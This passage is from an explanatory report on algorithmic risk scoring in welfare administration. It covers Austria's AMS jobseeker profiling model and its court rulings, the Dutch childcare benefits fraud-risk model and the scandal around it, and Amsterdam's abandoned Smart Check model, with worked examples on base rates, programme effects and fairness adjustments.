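Other characteristics matter more. Jakob's chance would fall to 58 percent if he were over 50, 56 percent if he had a health impairment, and 52 percent if he lived in the type of district with the worst coefficient. Citizenship makes less difference: his chance would be 70 percent if he were a citizen of a non-EU country and 74 percent if he were a citizen of another EU country. Oddly, the earlier spell of unemployment raises his chance, which would be 56 percent without it. That may be because seasonal workers lose their jobs every year and usually get them back.

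### Does a lower score mean less help?

The AMS argued that the model described existing disadvantages and directed help to the people who could use it best. In material for clients, it presented the score as a second opinion for advisers. The model counted care duties only for women, which its defenders said reflected the "harsh reality" of who does the caring, as Zezulka and Genin (2024) report in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*.

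Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, argued that the model turned past discrimination into reduced support. If employers have been turning mothers away, the records will show that mothers take longer to find work. The model then estimates a lower chance of employment for the next mother, and if that estimate falls below 25 percent, she loses access to the expensive programmes. Allhutter and colleagues also saw the model as part of a wider move towards austerity, in which welfare agencies push people to take responsibility for themselves. On that view, deleting the coefficient for women would not solve the main problem.

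Yet Eva's lower score gets her more help than Jakob gets. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) also says that a lower score could in theory bring more support, depending on how the agency used it. A penalty for women helps those near the upper threshold but hurts those near the lower one. Holl and colleagues published no coefficients for the long-term prediction, so outsiders can't work out how many women the penalty would have pushed into the low group.

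In the published figures for people with complete records who had just become unemployed, 39 percent of men and 21 percent of women were in the high group, and 3 percent of men and 5 percent of women were in the low group. The remaining 58 percent of men and 74 percent of women were in the middle group, where the AMS wanted to spend most. So at the start of unemployment, the AMS had a good answer to the charge that its model would take help away from women as a group.

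Its answer was less convincing for people who stayed unemployed. The low group included only 4 percent of all newly unemployed people with complete records, but 45 percent of those still unemployed after a year and 65 percent after two years. In Vienna, 29 percent of newly unemployed people with patchy work histories would have started in the low group.

The AMS could also cite a hit rate of 85 percent in the low group at the start of unemployment, meaning that 85 percent of these people did not find lasting work. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if everyone in a group has an estimated chance below 25 percent and the estimates are right on average, the hit rate has to be above 75 percent. Of the roughly 17,600 cases in the low group, about 2,600 ended in lasting work.

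### Five years in court

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the model, effective from the start of 2021. It said the AMS lacked a sufficient legal basis for processing the data and the scores amounted to automated decisions restricted by the GDPR. The AMS appealed and won in December 2020, but it had already deleted everything connected with the model that autumn because the ban also covered storing the data.

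The authority took the case to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023). According to the court's judgment, advisers would have had to use the model from 1 January 2021. The court overturned the lower court's judgment in favour of the AMS on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling that a score can itself be a decision if others rely on it heavily. The lower court then had to reconsider how much advisers would rely on AMAS.

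On 1 September 2025 the court again sided with the AMS. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* summarises the reasoning. Advisers had to interview each jobseeker before judging their chances, and had to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and the AMS would check for advisers who accepted every score. Advisers were also trained to consider things the model left out, such as motivation, debts and housing.

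The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendation even when they are free to reject it. The court saw no sign that AMS advisers would do so, given their instructions and the checks. But the court was judging how the AMS designed the system, and advisers with little time for each client might have behaved differently. The court also found that people in the low group could use 90 to 95 percent of support measures. This figure probably counts kinds of support rather than money, since the measures closed to them included expensive specialised training.

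The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The victory is of little practical use to the AMS. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, AMS head Johannes Kopf said that the deletion had destroyed almost all of a roughly €2.5 million investment and that the service would not revive the model. He added that today one would probably use AI instead of regressions.

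### A test on young people in Vienna

The judges had to decide who made the decisions, not whether the scores were accurate. Achterhold and colleagues tested the accuracy of the scores on 678 people under 25 who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They rebuilt the separate AMAS model for young people from its published coefficients and compared its short-term predictions with what happened. The AMS could not assign people this young to the low group, so the model only had to sort them into the high and middle groups.

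The model was right about 67 percent of the young people in the test. But only about a third of them found enough work to meet the target, so predicting that nobody would find work would have been just as accurate. Half of those the model put in the high group did not find work and might have needed the help they would have lost.

The errors differed by sex. Contrary to what the public debate would suggest, young women would have lost help because the youth model overestimated their chances of finding work. Being female raises the score in this model, with a coefficient of +0.20, although care duties lower it by 1.05. In the test, young women were 9 percentage points more likely than young men to find work, but the model put them in the high group 19 points more often. Among people who did not find work, it also wrongly gave women a high chance 19 points more often than men.

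These figures come from a test on only about 200 people, 30 percent of Achterhold and colleagues' sample. By their figures, the model put only about 20 of these people in the high group. The researchers also had to use survey answers about health and children in place of the AMS's own records.

They then adjusted the predictions separately for men and women. This cut the gap between the shares of men and women placed in the high group from 19 percentage points to 2, while accuracy fell from 67 to 64 percent. Achterhold and colleagues consider this loss of accuracy acceptable, but the adjusted model is less accurate than predicting that nobody will find work.

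### Who needs help and who benefits from it

Even a perfectly accurate AMAS would not have told the AMS where to spend its money. A lender wants to know whether a borrower will repay, so a prediction of default is close to what it needs. An employment service with a limited number of places on a course needs to know how much difference the course will make:

benefit = chance of finding work with the course − chance of finding work without it

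AMAS estimated neither of these chances. As Achterhold and colleagues point out, its data came from people who had received the usual help from advisers, so it predicted how jobseekers would do with the help that people like them normally got. If a course worked very well for one group, members of that group would get high scores and might then lose access to the course.

An invented example shows how misleading results can be without a comparison. Suppose the AMS sends 100 people from each of two groups on the same course:

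| | Middle group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Would find work without the course | 50 | 15 |
| Find work after the course | 60 | 27 |
| Extra people in work | 10 | 12 |

The course puts more extra people into work in the low group than in the middle group. At €3,000 a place, each extra person in work costs €25,000 in the low group and €30,000 in the middle group. But a manager who looks only at what happens after the course sees 27 successes in the low group and 60 in the middle group, and may well decide that the course is wasted on the low group.

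Eppel and colleagues suspect that the AMS made this mistake. In its leaflet *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), the social ministry (BMASGK) had promised an outside evaluation of the model's introduction, but nobody had tested the assumption that expensive programmes do little for the low group. The WIFO researchers sorted people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017 into the groups they would have belonged to, then compared programme participants with similar non-participants for up to five years.

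All four expensive programmes that the AMS wanted to concentrate on the middle group helped people into work. Wage subsidies and temporary jobs in non-profit projects clearly helped the low group more than the middle group. Grants for course fees raised employment by about the same number of percentage points in both groups. Training that the AMS bought from outside providers raised it by more percentage points in the middle group, but by a larger proportion in the low group.

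When the number of places is fixed, the gain in percentage points matters more than the proportional gain. If the invented course had raised the low group's successes only from 15 to 20, that would be an increase of a third, compared with a fifth in the middle group, but it would put only half as many extra people into work. So the AMS had a reasonable case for moving this kind of training towards the middle group, and Eppel and colleagues accept that this might have been more efficient, though at the low group's expense. But for wage subsidies and temporary jobs, the AMS's plan would have taken places from the people who gained most from them.

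Effects also varied widely within each group, so three groups were too crude for deciding who should get which support. Vienna's Chamber of Labour and the Austrian Trade Union Federation, which represent employees, commissioned the study. Its comparisons also depend on the AMS's records. If advisers picked the most motivated people for a programme, the study's estimate of the programme's effect will be too high.

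### Would profiling narrow the gender gap?

Zezulka and Genin simulated how different ways of using risk scores would affect long-term unemployment. Their data covered 64,296 people who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. Of the women, 43.6 percent became long-term unemployed, compared with 39.7 percent of the men.

The researchers estimated how much each of six programmes would help each person, and separately predicted each person's risk of long-term unemployment. They then used the risk scores to queue people in three ways, with each person in turn taking the available programme that would help them most. In a Belgian-style queue, the people at highest risk go first. In an Austrian-style queue, the middle 40 percent go first. The third queue is Belgian-style, but with scores adjusted to satisfy a common fairness rule, which requires the model to identify the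 same share of the women and men who become long-term unemployed.

| Gender gap in long-term unemployment | Existing number of places | Five times as many places |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 3.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Middle first | 3.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Highest risk first, with adjusted scores | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |

Profiling can therefore narrow the gap, but adding places does far more than reordering the queue. The first two queues produced the same overall rate of long-term unemployment, 38.6 percent with the existing places and 34.6 percent with five times as many, so putting people at high risk at the back did not reduce the overall rate.

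The fairness rule widened the gap because women's higher scores reflected a higher actual risk. The adjusted scores understated that risk, so fewer women got places on the best courses. The same would happen to Eva if the AMS deleted the coefficients for sex and care duties. Her predicted chance of finding work would rise to 71 percent, and she would lose her place in the middle group.

Choosing the right programme for each person, rather than assigning programmes at random, also cut long-term unemployment, by about 1.5 points with the existing places and 3.7 points with five times as many. On average, vocational training and computer courses cut a person's risk by about 11 points, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3. Caseworkers do not seem to choose well, since studies that Zezulka and Genin cite found their assignments in Switzerland, Belgium and Germany to be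 about as good as random.

The simulated gains are probably too large. Zezulka and Genin chose and judged the programmes with the same estimates, so a course that looked good partly by luck counts as a success. Their Austrian-style queue moves the riskiest 30 percent to the back, which is harsher than AMAS would have been at first. AMAS put 4 percent of newly unemployed people with complete records in the low group. They also assume that a course works as well for 5,000 people as for 1,000. If courses mainly help people get jobs that other jobseekers would have taken, the extra places would achieve much less.

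## Dutch fraud-risk scoring of benefit claimants

The Dutch tax authority used a risk score for more than six years to decide whose benefit claims to check. The score became part of a national scandal, the childcare benefits affair. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud. Official reports since then suggest that strict rules and officials' own conduct caused much of the harm, and that the scoring algorithm, which people often blame for the affair, was used to select some of the people to check.

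The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents with low incomes get the most. It pays in advance and checks later, so parents may have to repay money if their claim contains a mistake. In the early 2010s a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The case strengthened a focus on fraud that had been growing since 2011, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

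### What the model scored

The tax authority's staff built the model in 2013 for childcare and rent benefits. The Ministerie van Financiën (2021) explained in a letter to parliament that staff trained the model on claims they had already judged correct or incorrect. Each month, before paying out, the authority gave new claims and changes to existing ones a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

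The model used dozens of indicators. For childcare benefit, these included the claimant's income, whether they had a partner, how far the childcare was from home and whether they already owed benefit money. For rent benefit, one indicator was a rent divisible by ten, apparently because a round number suggested that the claimant hadn't copied the figure from the contract.

A high score meant that a claim resembled earlier incorrect claims, whether or not anyone had lied. A parliamentary inquiry later concluded that officials had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

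### How nationality and low income entered the score

One indicator was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff thought foreigners made more mistakes on their claims. On the May 2018 scorecard, being foreign apparently added 8 points and being Dutch subtracted 1. Nationality alone was never enough to trigger a check. The indicator became less predictive as the model received more examples of correct claims by foreigners. The authority dropped it for childcare claims in October 2018 and for rent claims after April 2019.

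The data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depended largely on lawful residence, which the model did not measure.

The data protection authority examined the scorecards and found that the risk model treated Dutch people with a second nationality the same as other Dutch people. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) instead repeats a common claim that the system penalised dual nationality. Officials did look up second nationalities, but in separate fraud investigations.

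Another indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the model's documentation described as a way to tell how long someone had lived in the Netherlands. For childcare benefit, the median age of the number was 2 years among people the model selected and 28 years among all claimants, so the indicator was a fairly direct proxy for being an immigrant.

*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official analysis from April 2022, compares the childcare claimants selected by the model with all childcare claimants:

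| | Selected | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Claimant's average income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |

Based on these shares, the model was about six times as likely to select a foreign claimant as a Dutch one. The nationality indicator alone can't explain this gap, because the selected group differed from other claimants in so many ways that changing one characteristic would probably not have kept a person off the list.

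The ministry's partial defence was that people with low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. Catching their mistakes early could have protected them from large repayments, one of the model's official aims, but whether it did depended on how staff carried out the checks.

### What a high score triggered

A high score first caused a delay. People with new claims received nothing until the check was over, which sometimes took months. People who already had a benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

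The staff who checked a claim did not know its score or why the model had selected it. If they found a problem, they asked for documents, and if the documents did not arrive, they could cut the benefit. Sometimes parents had sent the documents, but the authority had lost them or failed to record them properly.

According to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of these checks, staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of nearly 93,000 cases. In a sample of 600 childcare checks, staff wrote to 448 people, of whom 221 replied incompletely or not at all. Staff sent reminders to only 71 of those 221.

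The model's hit rate of 60 to 70 percent counts missing paperwork as a hit, so it may make the model look more accurate than it was. The authority also used the results of its checks to retrain the model. If a parent with poor Dutch didn't understand a letter, her failure to reply could therefore make similar parents look riskier. However, the authority also added randomly chosen claims to the training data, and the weight of nationality in the model fell over time, which is some evidence against a strong feedback loop.

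### How small errors became large debts

Until the end of 2019, the authority applied the law strictly. The Ministerie van Financiën (2022) told parliament that staff could stop and reclaim a childcare benefit if some information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

In a hypothetical case, a mother's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The state pays €9,000 and she is supposed to pay €1,000, but she pays only €900. Under a proportionate rule, she might keep 90 percent of the €9,900 that the childcare provider actually received, or €8,910, and return €90. Under an all-or-nothing rule, she has to return the whole €9,000, a hundred times as much. The €9,000 is about 60 percent of the average income of the people selected by the model. If she made the same mistake for three years, she would owe €27,000.

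### Separating the model from the rules and the officials

The model selected just over 80,000 people. By early 2024, the government had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the affair. The total number of recognised victims has since passed 40,000, so the model probably never selected most of these victims. Nearly three-quarters of its checks concerned rent benefit, not childcare.

The official study of the checks also examined whether people selected by the model fared worse than people selected in other ways. For childcare benefit, it compared them with people whom the authority checked because they received large benefits. Staff treated the model's group no more harshly, and in some ways slightly better. For example, among people who had not replied fully, staff sent reminders to 32 percent of the model's group and 7 percent of the other group. The authority's own employees reviewed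 the files, though two outside professors validated the study. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The study did not assess whether the decisions were right, so staff may have treated both groups equally unfairly.

Officials did further harm in their investigations of organised fraud, which often started with a suspected childcare agency and extended to the parents who used it. According to Amnesty International, parents who asked what evidence was missing often got no answer. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that from July 2013 officials requested monthly counts of claims by nationality. In two investigations they obtained a list of every claimant with a particular nationality. The authority's *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawful data processing.

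Officials sometimes used the risk scores in these investigations too. A study by the accounting firm PwC, which the Ministerie van Financiën (2023) summarised for parliament, found that the scores had helped to prompt only a handful of the investigations. One of these covered 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit. PwC could not count everyone affected, because officials occasionally shared scores internally and the authority kept no record of this.

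The model itself therefore did harm mainly by putting poor, single and foreign claimants through far more checks and delays than other people. The all-or-nothing rule turned checks into large debts, and officials made those debts hard to contest. If the authority had abolished the model but kept the rule, staff would still have ruined some families they selected by other methods. With proportionate corrections, few checks would have led to a debt of thousands of euros, though the checks would still have been discriminatory if the model had stayed in use.

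### Why most people flagged for a rare offence are innocent

Even a fairly accurate fraud score can produce many false accusations. Suppose, in an invented case, that 1 percent of 10,000 claimants commit fraud. A score flags 90 percent of the fraudsters and 5 percent of the honest claimants:

| | Fraudsters | Honest claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 |

The score is right about 95 percent of all claimants, yet 495 of the 585 people it flags, or 85 percent, are innocent. If f is the share of claimants who commit fraud, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

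0.9f ÷ [0.9f + 0.05(1 − f)]

If 1 percent of claimants commit fraud, about 15 percent of flagged people are guilty. That share reaches half only when about 5 percent of claimants commit fraud. It rises to 82 percent when 20 percent of claimants do, although the score is no better at telling fraudsters from honest people.

The agency could raise the cut-off. If the score then flags 60 percent of fraudsters and 0.5 percent of honest claimants, it flags 60 fraudsters and about 50 honest claimants, but misses 40 fraudsters instead of 10.

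A flagged person in the original example is still 15 times as likely to be guilty as the average claimant, so the score is useful for deciding whom to call first, though the 495 innocent people would receive an unnecessary call. If the agency instead stops payments as soon as the score flags someone, those 495 people lose their income.

### Recognition and compensation in 2026

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation. The government pays at least €30,000 to those it recognises as victims, and by early 2026 it had finished nearly all the assessments.

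The number of recognised victims is an unreliable count of the people harmed. In June 2026, Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said that the government wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents after senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings. If the figure is right, up to half of the recognised victims may not have met the criteria. NRC found that the wrongful recognitions had delayed help for the other victims. The finance ministry is not reclaiming the money.

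Many parents are also claiming for further losses. The government wants to make an offer to everyone entitled to this extra compensation by the end of 2027. The foundation that handles most of these claims, SGH, was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget for the whole operation at nearly €12 billion and reports that thousands of objections are still waiting.

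Victims' children may have their own claims. A court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children in a judgment published on 25 November 2026, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

### What happened to the families

The evidence on victims' later income, debt and housing is mostly descriptive. Many victims were poor before the authority pursued them, so their later hardship can't all be due to the affair. A letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, summarises a report on young people from affected families. Half of the respondents said money problems had delayed their studies, made them drop out or led them to a lower level of education. The respondents had approached the children's ombudsmen themselves, and there was no comparison group.

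The most disputed question is whether the affair led authorities to take children away from their parents. GGZ Totaal's *Toeslagenaffaire 1675 uithuisgeplaatste kinderen 555 zijn nog steeds niet thuis* reports a count by CBS, the national statistics office. Since 2015, 1,675 children of victims had been placed in foster families or institutions, and 555 were still living away from home at the end of 2021. The count alone doesn't show how many of these children would have been removed without the affair.

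CBS's *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022) compared victims' families with similar families that the affair had not affected. It found no sign that victims' children were more likely to be placed under child-protection measures. But the result depends on how similar the families were, and an average could hide serious harm to a small number of children.

The government-appointed Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen reached a different conclusion in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). It interviewed parents and children, studied case files, and concluded that wrongful repayment demands had played a large part in the families' problems, and so in the removals. Interviews can show how a debt contributed to one family's crisis, but not how often similar families without that debt ended up in the same position.

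In 2023 CBS drew up a plan to test whether it could measure other effects of the affair by matching victims with similar people. Comparing people who scored just above and just below a month's cut-off for checks might be better, although this would measure only the effect of being checked because of the model.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about such failures when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city consulted academics and chose a model whose workings people could inspect. The city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model used 15 pieces of information and learned from historical data.

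The city tested for bias by comparing how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups. Early versions were biased against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data.

A common version of reweighting changes how much each past case counts so that every group has the same suspicion rate. Suppose the old files cover 100 migrants, 60 of whom caseworkers found suspicious, and 100 other people, 40 of whom they found suspicious. The modeller counts each suspicious migrant as 50 ÷ 60 = 0.83 of a case and each unsuspicious one as 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. In the other group, each suspicious person counts as 1.25 and each unsuspicious one as 0.83. Both groups then have a weighted suspicion rate of 50 percent, so the model is less likely to associate signs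 of being a migrant with risk.

After the correction, the city reported that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than employees at identifying applications worth investigating. In 2023 the city prepared to try the model on real applications.

In the pilot, the model still treated some groups unfairly. The direction of the bias had changed, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city found the model neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center, which presents a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports and two news organisations. The Rainforest Journalism Fund says the city abandoned the system because of the remaining bias.

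Reweighting balances the data in old case files, which cover only people whom caseworkers chose to investigate. New applicants may differ from them, just as pymetrics' test players may have differed from the people who applied for a particular job. If they do, a correction that works on the old files can be too weak or too strong for new applicants.

A council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project before the pilot. O'Sullivan argues more generally that spreading fraud investigations evenly across racial groups does not help if the mass surveillance of poor people is itself wrong. The childcare benefits affair partly supports this argument, because the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even if the model had selected them evenly. But a city that pays welfare has to check some applications, and a model that found the same number of problems with fewer investigations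 would have spared some honest applicants. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, its caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. In the city's own tests, they had treated groups less equally than the model did.
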